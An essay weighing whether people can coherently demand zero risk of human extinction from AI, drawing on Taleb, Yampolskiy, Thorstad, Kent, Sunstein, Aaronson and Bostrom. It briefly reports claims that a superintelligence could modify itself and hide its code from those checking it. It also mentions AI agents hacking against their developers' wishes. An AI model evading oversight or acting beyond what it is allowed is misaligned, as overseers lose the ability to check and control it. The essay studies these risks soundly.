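Suppose an activity has a probability *p* of causing extinction each time people do it, and the outcomes are independent, so surviving once makes the next attempt neither safer nor more dangerous. Humanity survives one attempt with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of extinction within *n* attempts is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

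If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, the total chance is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 459. The total after 100 attempts is less than the 100% that adding the percentages would give, because an attempt can cause extinction only if humanity survived all the earlier ones. If the chance is one in a million per attempt, the total is 0.01% after 100 attempts and reaches 50% after about 693,000. At one attempt a year, that would take more than twice as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

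However small *p* is, the chance of extinction approaches 100% as the attempts continue. But it matters how long that takes. ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders* quotes DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as saying in 2011 that humanity will probably go extinct eventually, but that "there's a big difference" between this happening within a year of human-level AI and within a million years.

The formula overstates the danger when the risk of every attempt depends on the same unknown fact. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a type of experiment is harmless and a 50% chance that each run has a 2% chance of killing everyone. The first run then carries a 1% risk, but a hundred runs carry a 43% risk instead of the 63% the formula gives, and no number of runs can raise the risk above 50%.

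### Taleb's gambler

Nassim Taleb is a former trader who studies rare and extreme events. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) compare humanity to a gambler facing ruin, a loss so complete that the gambler can't return to the table. Someone who takes a "one-off" risk of ruin and survives has the same reason to take another, and if they keep doing so, they will eventually be ruined. At the paper's example risk of one in ten thousand per exposure, the chance of ruin is 63% after 10,000 exposures and 99% after about 46,000. They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

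Joseph Miller of PauseAI would accept a one in ten thousand risk of extinction for each new GPT model. A hundred models at that level would carry a total risk of about 1%. The total would reach near certainty only if companies released tens of thousands of models, each equally dangerous.

Taleb and his co-authors also make an argument that doesn't depend on repetition. They say that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit could justify taking a one-in-a-trillion risk even once.

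They don't apply this argument strictly, though. They would let people go ahead once there was "scientific near-certainty" about safety, and they consider some risks "practically of probability zero". They aren't troubled by uncertainty that raises a probability of ruin from 10^-40 to 10^-30. But an infinite loss multiplied by 10^-40 is still infinite, so they must be ignoring probabilities below some de minimis limit.

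Their rule also covers only harm that can spread through a whole system. They would weigh the costs and benefits of small amounts of nuclear power in the usual way, because an accident stays local. Crossing a street doesn't count as risking ruin, because one pedestrian's death doesn't cause everyone else's. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants and spread around the world. By this test, the rule would also cover a superintelligence that could copy itself across the internet.

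A clean safety record does little to reassure Taleb and colleagues. One player's survival doesn't show that Russian roulette is safe. To be 95% confident that an activity has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each time, you would need about 3,000 attempts without a disaster. Anyone looking back will always find a record free of human extinction, because extinction would leave nobody to look. Taleb and colleagues do trust nature's record, since life has survived trillions of small variations over three billion years, but new technologies have no comparable record.

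### Drawing the line today

The LessWrong post *On extinction risk over time and AI* uses the same mathematics to argue that humanity must stop taking such risks immediately. It describes people who will risk extinction for a large enough benefit. New benefits will keep turning up, so someone will keep persuading them until one of the risks kills everyone, unless they refuse at some point. They might agree to refuse in future but want to take one more risk first. They could use the same excuse next time, so they will keep putting off the refusal unless they refuse now.

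The author compares repeated extinction risks to playing Russian roulette a hundred times, with a million dollars for each round you survive. If you spin the cylinder every time, your chance of surviving all hundred rounds is about one in 83 million, and raising the prize to a billion dollars wouldn't help. But the comparison depends on the odds in each round. Plenty of people would play if each round had a one-in-a-million chance of killing them, since they would have a 99.99% chance of surviving all hundred and leaving with 100 million dollars.

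The weak step in the argument is the claim that a risk that is reasonable to take once will be reasonable to take again. A nuclear plant tracks each worker's total radiation dose, so it can send a worker into a contaminated room once without sending them in every day. Humanity could in principle track total extinction risk in the same way and refuse any project that would take it over a set limit.

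The argument is more convincing as a warning about how governments and companies behave. Governments may be unable to keep the total risk under a limit, especially when nobody can measure the risks and every company insists that its own project is the exception. A limit of zero would be easier to enforce, but a government that gives in to pressure to relax a 1% limit may also give in to pressure to relax a limit of zero.

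### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who wants hard limits on self-improving AI, argues that even a single system poses a repeated risk. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he says that researchers can become 99.9% sure a system is safe, and surer still by spending more, but can never reach 100%. He says that if the system makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, something will go wrong. He calls a superintelligence that never fails a "perpetual safety machine" and thinks it is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

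A billion decisions a second adds up to about 3 × 10^18 decisions over a century. To keep the total chance of extinction at 1%, the average chance per decision would have to be about one in 3 × 10^20. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) gives a more modest example of a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second, one in a billion of which ends in catastrophe. That system would cause a catastrophe every 11.6 days on average, or about 31 a year.

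These calculations assume that every decision carries a separate chance of extinction, but software doesn't usually work that way. A calculator that has correctly added two and two doesn't run a new risk of getting it wrong each time you ask. Most of an AI system's decisions, such as which word to put next in an email, also couldn't kill everyone, however badly they turned out. Fridman raised a similar objection with Yampolskiy, saying it is a big leap from doing something unintended to destroying civilisation. Yampolskiy replied that the damage grows with the system's abilities. That is a reason to expect worse accidents from more capable systems, but it doesn't show that every decision risks extinction.

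Yampolskiy's better reason to expect the risk to keep returning is that a superintelligence would keep changing. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks the interview down into premises, includes his claims that such a system would go on learning, modify itself and deal with malicious people. It could also store parts of its code where whoever was checking it couldn't reach them. A proof that today's version is safe might not apply to tomorrow's, so each change would bring a new risk, not necessarily smaller than the last. Yampolskiy also points out that we can't get a "new humanity" the way a hacking victim can get a new credit card.

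Elsewhere he has stated the idea as a general law. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes his thesis that "Every security system will eventually fail" and his advice to wait longer if a system hasn't failed yet. No safety record could refute this law, because a system that has worked for a thousand years might fail tomorrow. The law also doesn't specify when a system will fail, which matters because a failure in ten years calls for a very different policy from one in ten million.

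Yampolskiy's demands have become stricter. In 2024 he told Fridman that a pause should last until developers could explain, predict and control their systems, and would become a permanent ban only if this proved impossible. In September 2026 he told the podcast The Great Simplification that "a pause is not enough" and that people should never create general superintelligence, although he would keep narrow tools that cure specific diseases. His position doesn't depend on zero tolerance for risk, because his estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity, which Fridman gives as 99.99% with many more nines, is above almost any limit someone might set.

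### Risks that shrink

Repeated risks lead to near-certain extinction only if they don't shrink fast enough. Suppose the first attempt at something has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and each later attempt has half the risk of the one before. These risks never add up to more than 2%, however many attempts there are. The overall chance of extinction can't be greater than that sum, so humanity has about a 98% chance of surviving every attempt, even though none of the risks is zero.

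Humanity has some chance of surviving an endless series of independent extinction risks, each below 100%, if their sum is finite, and no chance if it is infinite. The sum can be infinite even when each risk is smaller than the one before. If the risks are 1%, then a half of 1%, a third of 1%, a quarter of 1% and so on, their sum grows without limit and extinction is eventually certain. But the chance of extinction is still only about 13% after a million of these risks, and it doesn't pass 50% until there have been nearly 10^30.

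| Risk at each attempt | Chance of extinction after 100 attempts | After 10,000 | If the attempts never end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 63% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| One in a million every time | 0.01% | 1% | 100% |
| 1%, divided by the number of the attempt | 5% | 9% | 100% |
| 1%, halving every time | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Someone who wants humanity to last should therefore limit the total risk. A world regulator could, for example, allow a total extinction risk of 1% for all time, and let the first dangerous project use half of it, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Each project would have to be safer than the last, but none would have to be perfectly safe. A fixed limit for each year wouldn't work in the very long run, because the same small risk, repeated every year, adds up without limit.

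A limit on the total risk implies a limit of zero on each act only if you add several assumptions. One is that the occasions for taking the risk will never end, and another is that nobody can ever reduce the risk below some floor, such as one in a million. Accepting the risk every time would then end in extinction. But accepting a one-in-a-million risk ten times and then stopping would carry a total risk of only one in 100,000, so you also have to assume that people who start accepting such risks won't stop.

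The argument also depends on refusal being safe. If humanity faces other dangers, refusing every new technology doesn't bring the total risk to zero, and it makes things worse if one of those technologies would have removed more risk than it added.

### Could AI end the series?

*the unknowable catastrophe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts playing Russian roulette once for a large sum of money with having to play every year. Building superintelligence would be more like playing once if the machine then protected humanity from every other danger. A commenter on the LessWrong post raised this objection, writing that an AI company that succeeds has done more than survive one more draw from "the extinction urn", because success promises lasting safety with "no future draws".

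Suppose humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction every century without superintelligence. Building one would carry a single 5% risk of extinction, but if it went well, there would be no further danger from any source. Humanity would then have a 95% chance of surviving indefinitely. If people never built it, their chance of survival would fall below 95% after a little more than five centuries and to 37% after a hundred. In this case, repeated risk is a reason to take the 5% gamble. Nick Bostrom has compared this choice to that of a patient who may accept dangerous surgery to escape a fatal disease. People alive today would be less safe, though, because they would face a 5% risk instead of a 1% risk this century.

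Another option is to delay building superintelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that a delay gives researchers more time to align superintelligence with human values, but leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered organisms. A delay therefore tends to reduce the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all the others, and to increase it if that danger is relatively low.

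In the example, suppose that waiting a century would cut the risk from AI from 5% to 1%. Humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving the wait and a 99% chance of surviving AI, or about 98% overall, compared with 95% if it built AI at once. Waiting a second century couldn't improve those odds, because it would add another 1% risk from other dangers and remove at most 1% from AI. A rule of zero acceptable risk would therefore forbid the policy that gives humanity the best chance of survival, which is to wait a century and then accept a 1% risk from AI.

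The commenter who raised the objection also favours a long pause, but for a different reason. They think the risk of literal extinction from anything other than AI is vanishingly small for the foreseeable future, and that the technology most likely to change that, advanced biotechnology, is probably many decades away. If so, waiting would barely reduce humanity's chance of survival and would give researchers time to work on alignment. The commenter adds that a single company can't choose a long pause on its own, since its rivals would probably build the AI instead.

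The LessWrong post accepts part of the objection, so it makes an exception for AI that lowers the overall risk of extinction, perhaps by helping countries switch to clean energy or reduce their nuclear arsenals. It concedes that AI may be far from offsetting the extinction risk it creates, but says the possibility is worth investigating.

The author's other exception, for a fate worse than extinction, applies only if that fate is likely enough. The author's example is a Chinese government that uses AI to rule the world like the regime in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. But American AI companies already argue that they must stay ahead of China, and they could repeat this before every new model. Without a high standard of evidence, the exception permits the endless series of one-off risks that the author wanted to stop.

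Taleb and colleagues distrust remedies that bring new risks of ruin. They compare the argument that genetically modified crops will prevent famine to urging poor people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They also argue that a new intervention against a danger is likely to have unforeseen consequences, and that it is often wiser to remove the cause. That is good advice when a safer remedy exists, as they say is the case for hunger. It is harder to apply to a superintelligence that would prevent other extinctions, because refusing it would also leave humanity exposed to ruin.

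### Ord and Thorstad on the time of perils

Something other than AI might also end the series of repeated risks. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations enter a "time of perils" when they first gain the power to destroy themselves, and that some survive it by learning to restrain that power. Toby Ord similarly compares humanity to a child whose power has grown faster than its wisdom, and hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. If the danger lasts only a few centuries and then falls close to zero, the sum of all future risks could be finite.

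The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this will happen. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) starts with a simple model in which the risk *r* is the same in every century. The expected number of future centuries that humanity survives is then (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four at a risk of 20% per century and nearly a thousand at 0.1%.

The argument from repetition is hard to combine with the claim that extinction would destroy a vast future. If humanity faces a 20% risk every century, its expected future is short, so the expected loss from extinction now is far smaller than people who speak of trillions of future lives suppose. In this model, removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century of human life. Extinction would still kill everyone alive, but the harm would not be infinite. The expected loss is enormous only if the risk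 falls to a very low level, and then humanity no longer faces the same danger every century.

Thorstad finds that the future is hugely valuable in expectation only if the dangerous period is short and the risk after it is very low. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during that period and 0.1% afterwards. If the period lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 16 centuries of human life. If it lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century, because humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving that long.

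Thorstad then argues that Ord doesn't explain how greater wisdom would reduce the risk so far or so quickly. Political unity might help, because a country that cares only about its own people may neglect dangers to everyone else. China and India, however, each contain more than 15% of the world's population already. Even for a country with only 5%, joining a world government would make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to its leaders, and Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by much more than a factor of twenty. Governments could also become more patient by giving future generations a voice, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

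Thorstad considers a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner a better argument. In this model, extinction risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they put more of their workers and research into safety. Under some conditions, the risk first rises and then falls exponentially towards zero, much like the halving series in the table, which gives humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

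Thorstad objects that the dangers people worry about most, such as AI and engineered pathogens, come from new technology rather than consumption. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a machine that deflects asteroids from Earth could also send one towards it. The model also assumes that a society divides its resources in the best possible way, but real countries have reason to leave safety spending to others, because each bears only part of the loss if humanity dies out.

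Settling other planets would help mainly against natural disasters. Ord puts the natural risk at one in ten thousand per century, so removing it would barely change his total of one in six. Rendall (2024) opens *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad's treatment of this question, by conceding that humanity is probably doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer".

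Superintelligence is the most obvious candidate for a game-changer, but Thorstad leaves it out because the questions it raises are too large for one paper. His criticism of Ord therefore doesn't settle whether AI could end the series. Yampolskiy's argument is more relevant to that question, because a machine that protects humanity from everything else must stay safe for as long as it exists. If the superintelligence in the earlier example carried its own 1% risk every century, humanity would have taken the 5% gamble and still faced the same danger as before.

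## If every action carries some risk, can the demand be for zero?

Nobody can be certain that an action has no chance of ending humanity. A rule that literally allowed no risk of extinction would therefore forbid building AI, but also driving to the shops or staying in bed. Some defenders of the demand respond to this objection by keeping the zero but changing what it applies to, while others accept a very small probability instead.

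A probability here measures how confident someone is, given their evidence. If you give a claim a probability of exactly zero, no evidence can change your mind about it. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs, multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the new evidence, and zero times anything is zero. You may be that sure that no triangle has four sides, but it would be rash to be that sure of anything about the physical world. The danger itself may still be zero. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, writes that the risk of one feared accident at a particle collider is precisely zero if current theory is right. But current theory could be wrong, so the probability we give the accident should be above zero.

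The philosopher Dylan Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, imagines a man choosing between two grocery shops. The road to one passes a diplomatic building, so he might crash into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Spending money at the other would help keep it open, and its bright orange packaging might one day put a powerful customer in a rash mood. Both stories are absurd, but neither has a probability of zero, so a man who accepts no risk of extinction can't use either shop. This is Huemer's objection to absolute bans, applied to extinction.

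### Sunstein on paralysis

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) makes a similar argument against the strong precautionary principle, under which governments must regulate any activity that might cause harm, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that the principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because precautions create dangers too. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in tap water may cost so much that people turn to private wells, which can contain even more arsenic.

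Sunstein thinks people overlook such dangers because they look at one risk at a time and tend to assume that nature is harmless until someone interferes with it. He doesn't oppose caution in general, and he thinks governments are right to spend money on preventing unlikely disasters. Most people would likewise rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average.

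Most of his examples don't affect a rule that covers only extinction. Someone who accepts no chance of extinction can still accept contaminated wells, because they won't kill everyone. But if refusing AI also carries some chance of extinction, for example because AI would have stopped an engineered plague, a limit of zero rules out both building AI and refusing it. A defender could answer that the rule covers what people do and not what they fail to prevent. That removes the contradiction, but the defender may then have to accept a higher chance of extinction to avoid any chance of causing it themselves.

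### Pascal's mugging

People who act on every chance of disaster, however small, are also easy to exploit. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people if you refuse. You don't believe him, but he can name a number so large that even a tiny chance he is telling the truth, multiplied by that many deaths, outweighs five dollars. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the idea into a dialogue in which a mugger talks Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising an enormous reward. The trick works because expected loss is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the average loss if it happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this formula doesn't settle how much humanity's future is worth, so the mugger can name whatever stakes he needs.

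Balfour's mugger uses more ordinary numbers. In a pub, he tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. He says the brewery that makes the pub's ale could finish a vaccine in time if it sold one more pint, so Pascal should buy him one. Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and the vaccine story a one-in-a-million chance, so the chance that both are true is one in a quadrillion. But ten quadrillion people could still live on Earth if humanity survives, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early from something else. That reduces the benefit to a tenth of a life, which still easily justifies the price of a pint.

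A person who accepts no risk of extinction is even more vulnerable to Pascal's mugging than someone who weighs expected value. Suppose a stranger in a pub threatens to release a plague that will kill everyone unless this person buys him a pint. The stranger doesn't need to argue that the number of future lives at stake makes up for the tiny chance that he is telling the truth, because even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance is more than zero. If someone at the next table then claims that buying the pint will release the plague, both buying and refusing carry some risk, and the person's rule forbids both.

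A person can worry about an unlikely disaster without falling for Pascal's mugging. Bengio argues in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves serious attention because the impact could be so large. That is ordinary prudence if the probability is 1%, and it becomes a mugging only if he would accept the same argument at one in a quadrillion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two standard ways to keep tiny probabilities from dominating a decision. One is to limit how much any outcome can matter, so that the mugger can't keep raising the stakes. This is hard to justify when lives are at stake, because saving one person doesn't seem to matter less after you have saved two others. The other is to ignore very small probabilities, which is also the most obvious way to defend the demand for zero.

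### Risks too small to count

On this reading, "zero" is shorthand for a de minimis risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that absolute moral rules can guide risky choices if people ignore small enough chances of breaking them. If the limit isn't too low, the rules no longer forbid the man to go shopping or require Pascal to hand over his money.

Kent considers a risk of extinction negligible only if it amounts to far less than one expected death, because nobody would call an experiment's danger negligible if it were certain to kill one person. With eight billion people alive, the probability of extinction would have to be far below one in eight billion. He then derived a stricter limit from British rules on nuclear waste, which he read as forbidding more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. The world's population is more than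 a billion times larger than that, so a consistent limit for extinction would be about 10^-15 per year. Counting everyone who might live during the next billion years lowers the limit to 10^-22 per year.

The median estimates of AI risk from the 2022 forecasting tournament are millions of times higher than the loosest of these limits. Joseph Miller of PauseAI would accept a risk of one in ten thousand for each new GPT model, which is 800,000 times higher than the loosest limit.

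None of these limits is zero, though, and the choice between them has odd results. With a limit of one in eight billion, Pascal could ignore the mugger's one-in-a-quadrillion risk, but with a limit of 10^-22 he would have to buy the pint. He might also have to stop driving. Suppose a trip to the shop has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone, the victim had a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a nuclear war, and such a war has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. The trip then has a 10^-19 chance of causing extinction, which is a thousand times what the strictest limit allows in a whole year.

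Kent answers the objection that such strict limits would make progress impossible by saying that regulators already limit many risks to one in a million, and that research could probably make the risk from a specific kind of accident far smaller. He would reconsider the policy if it became clear that nobody could apply it consistently. His answer is good for an accident that scientists can study, but less convincing for the envoy on the road, because nobody could investigate every such chain of events.

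The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists objections to ignoring small probabilities, one of which is that the result depends on how you divide up the possibilities. A one-in-a-million chance that AI kills everyone might consist of a million scenarios with a one-in-a-trillion chance each, all small enough to ignore. The limit therefore has to apply to the total chance of extinction by any route. It also has to cover many decisions together, because small risks add up when people keep taking them. With these changes the reply works, but it replaces zero with a small number.

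### No increase over background risk

Humanity already faces some risk of extinction, so a defender could demand that AI not add to it. *On extinction risk over time and AI* moved towards this position after a commenter objected that AI "merely" changes the likelihood of extinction. It dropped its original title, "Is taking extinction risk reasonable?", and suggested asking whether it is reasonable to increase the probability.

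Under a looser version, which Kent calls the argument of dominant risk, a new danger is acceptable if it is smaller than the dangers people already face, or smaller than the natural ones they can't avoid. To apply it, you need to know how large the natural risk is.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated how high the natural risk of extinction could be, given how long humans have survived. If the yearly extinction rate is *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human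 species, has lasted about two million years, and the same one-in-ten threshold gives a limit of one in 870,000 per year.

Only species that survive can make this calculation, so their long record of survival might be luck. But if the risk were high, most species that survived long enough to do science would have developed it early, so their records would be short. In the simplest model that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested, correcting for this survivorship bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two. The bias is severe only if science had almost no chance of developing early, which they find implausible.

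The table compares these limits with the risk from AI. The first two rows spread the median estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament evenly over the 78 years to 2100, and the third assumes one new GPT model a year at the highest risk Miller would accept.

| Risk from AI | Per year | Relative to 1 in 14,000 | Relative to 1 in 87,000 | Relative to 1 in 870,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,500 | 0.7 times | 4 times | 42 times |
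| AI experts, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 5 times | 33 times | 335 times |
| Miller's limit | 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 times | 9 times | 87 times |

AI is safer than nature in only one of the nine comparisons, and that one is misleading because one in 14,000 is an upper limit on the natural risk. The actual risk could be a thousand times lower and still be consistent with humanity's record of survival. A company that claimed the right to run a risk of one in 14,000 would be exploiting the limits of what scientists can infer from that record. Kent describes a much stricter "asteroid test", which allows a risk of only about one in a billion per year, roughly the chance that a large asteroid wipes out humanity.

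Kent doubts that natural dangers can justify artificial ones at all. Nearly everyone alive will die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 people a year couldn't use that as an excuse. A new risk smaller than the natural one still adds to the total, so a demand that AI risk stay below the natural level replaces zero with a small number.

Under the strict version, the acceptable net increase in extinction risk is still zero, so AI is allowed only if it removes at least as much risk as it adds. Eliminating every natural extinction risk probably wouldn't be enough to meet that condition. If the natural risk is below one in 87,000 per year, removing it would lower the chance of extinction over 78 years by less than 0.09 percentage points, about a quarter of what the superforecasters expect AI to add.

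AI would therefore have to reduce the dangers that people create, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think are probably greater than the natural ones. They point out that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the risk of extinction that year was at least one in 3,000, more than four times the highest upper limit they give for natural causes.

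How much extinction risk AI could offset depends on which estimates you believe. In the forum discussion *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing AI?*, Miller quotes Toby Ord's figure of one in 30 for an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic. If we treat that as an extinction risk, which probably overstates it, AI that halved the danger would remove about 1.7 percentage points. That would offset an added risk of 0.38%, but not one of 3%.

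Another participant thinks Ord's numbers are many orders of magnitude too high, and puts the extinction risk from nuclear war at about six in a trillion per year. If every other danger is that small, AI could lower the total risk only very slightly by reducing them, so a rule that AI must not raise the total is nearly as strict as a rule that it must pose no risk. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, gives one reason to expect low figures. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves.

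If AI would lower the total risk of extinction, refusing it would be reckless for anyone who wants humanity to survive. But whether it would lower the risk depends on what you compare it with. A careful company might lower the risk compared with a world where a careless rival builds the same system first, yet raise it compared with a world where nobody builds it. Every company has a reason to choose the first comparison, because it makes building the system look safer.

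### Only credible dangers count

The computer scientist Andrew Ng complains in *Exaggerated fear of AI is causing real harm* that arguments about extinction amount to "it could happen". He says he can't prove that AI won't wipe people out, but he also can't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to do so. Someone who demands zero risk can agree about the aliens and apply the limit only to dangers with a credible mechanism, meaning an explanation, backed by some evidence, of how the disaster would happen. This would exclude the orange packaging and the plague in the pub.

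Ng finds the explanations he has heard of how AI could cause human extinction vague. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's argument about superintelligence with the wrong goals is more specific. The hacking by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is evidence that AI systems can act in ways their developers didn't want, but not that they could kill everyone, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the whole mechanism is credible.

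For dangers that pass the test, the limit stays at zero. But credibility is a matter of degree, so someone still has to set a cutoff for how much evidence is enough. The reply also doesn't answer Sunstein, who already assumes that a danger needs some scientific plausibility before the precautionary principle applies. His examples have credible dangers on both sides. The same is true of AI if refusing it would leave people more exposed to engineered pandemics, which are at least as easy to explain as a hostile superintelligence.

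### Putting the burden of proof on developers

In 1998, a group of scientists, officials and activists issued the Wingspread statement, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) defends this approach against Sunstein, arguing that it makes clear to companies that they must research the risks they create. Applied to AI, it would require a developer to make the case that its system was safe, without campaigners first having to prove that the system would kill anyone.

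The rule has no definite meaning until someone decides how strong that case must be. Sunstein quotes two different standards. Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate subcommittee that activities should wait until scientific evidence shows that "the damage will not occur", which amounts to a demand for zero. The law professor Richard Stewart describes a version that requires companies to show "no appreciable risk", which is a de minimis limit. Sunstein thinks the burden may be impossible to meet for technologies such as nuclear power and genetically modified food.

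Shifting the burden of proof doesn't prevent paralysis either, because critics could ask those who propose a ban to prove that the ban is safe. The Wingspread statement partly addresses this problem because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, it also requires examining the full range of alternatives, "including no action", which Sunstein leaves out when he quotes the statement. But a limit of zero can't help anyone choose between alternatives that all carry some risk.

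### Refusal without an estimate

Someone recovering from alcoholism may refuse every drink without believing that the next one would ruin them. They follow a policy because judging each drink separately has gone badly before. A person can refuse superintelligence in the same way, and Stop AI's call for a permanent ban fits this reading. The demand is then for zero such machines, however likely it is that one of them would be harmless.

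The philosopher Hans Jonas provides some support for this attitude. He argued in *Technology and Responsibility* that modern technology has given human action a kind of ethical importance without precedent in traditional ethics. According to transnational.live's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023), he wanted people to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". This principle makes no reference to probability, and it protects people's autonomy and dignity as well as their survival. But it doesn't settle whether to allow an act that is probably harmless but might be fatal, so it permits refusing such acts without requiring it.

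A policy of refusal avoids the original objection better than the other replies. People can always obey it by declining to build a particular machine, and a mugger gains nothing from someone who never pays muggers. But its supporters still rely on an estimate of risk when they choose to refuse superintelligence and not grocery shopping, even if they never consult it again. They may also need to make exceptions, just as a recovering alcoholic would probably take a medicine containing alcohol if it were the only cure for a fatal disease.

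Suppose a developer could show that a new system had a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction. The table shows which replies would allow it.

| Reply | What has to be zero? | Would it allow the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Risks too small to count | Nothing | Yes, if the limit is one in eight billion; no, at Kent's stricter limits |
| Smaller than natural risk | Nothing | Yes |
| No increase in total risk | The net increase | Only if the system removed at least as much risk as it added |
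| Only credible dangers count | The risk from credible dangers | No, if the danger is credible |
| Burden of proof on developers | Depends on the standard | Yes, for "no appreciable risk"; no, if they must prove that no harm will occur |
| Policy of refusal | The number of such systems | No |

The replies differ much less at today's estimates of extinction risk. If the chance of extinction is 0.38% or more, a developer is most likely to be allowed to go ahead under the demand for no increase in total risk, and then only if AI would prevent enough other disasters.

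## What would refusing every extinction risk cost?

Anyone who refuses AI because it might cause extinction also gives up the benefits it would have brought, such as cures, wealth and discoveries. Under a threshold of zero, there is no limit to how much they would give up. People who would accept some risk usually ask how much the benefits are worth. Some calculate a break-even probability, the extinction risk at which the expected gains and losses of going ahead are equal. Their figures run from under 1% to over 97%, depending largely on whose lives and which benefits they count.

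### Aaronson's Faust parameter

Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter" is the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept if everyone could then learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as what came before the Big Bang and why there is anything at all. In *Should GPT exist?*, written in February 2023 while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI, he said it "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

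If the catastrophe were extinction, a 2% chance of it would amount to 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson based his figure on how much he values knowledge, not on a calculation, and someone less curious could reasonably choose a far lower one.

Some readers mistook Aaronson's 2% limit for his estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he replied that he had never said that, but then also gave about 2% as the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction. Since that estimate was at his limit, the answers alone would barely justify going ahead. He favoured continuing, "with extreme caution", because he thought AI was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

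Like Sunstein, Aaronson cites opposition to nuclear power as a warning against refusing a technology, because the activists who fought it in the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were saving the world. But no reactor threatened to cause human extinction, so their mistake is little help in weighing that risk against the costs of refusal.

### Bostrom's risky surgery

Nick Bostrom considers a much larger benefit, a vastly longer life for everyone now alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the usual comparison, because people are dying anyway. About 170,000 die every day, and the rest of us will die within decades.

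His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's risk at that level, life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That equals 40 years when *x* is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

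On the same assumptions, accepting a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would take about 12 hours off each person's expected life, in return for 1,360 extra years. A person who accepts no risk of extinction would have to turn that down.

The break-even probability falls quickly as the benefit shrinks. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the break-even probability would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It also depends on how long a person has left to live. With the same 20 extra years, a patient with five years left would gain at any risk below 80%, but a young adult with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25%. Bostrom therefore expects the old and the sick to have more reason to want an early launch.

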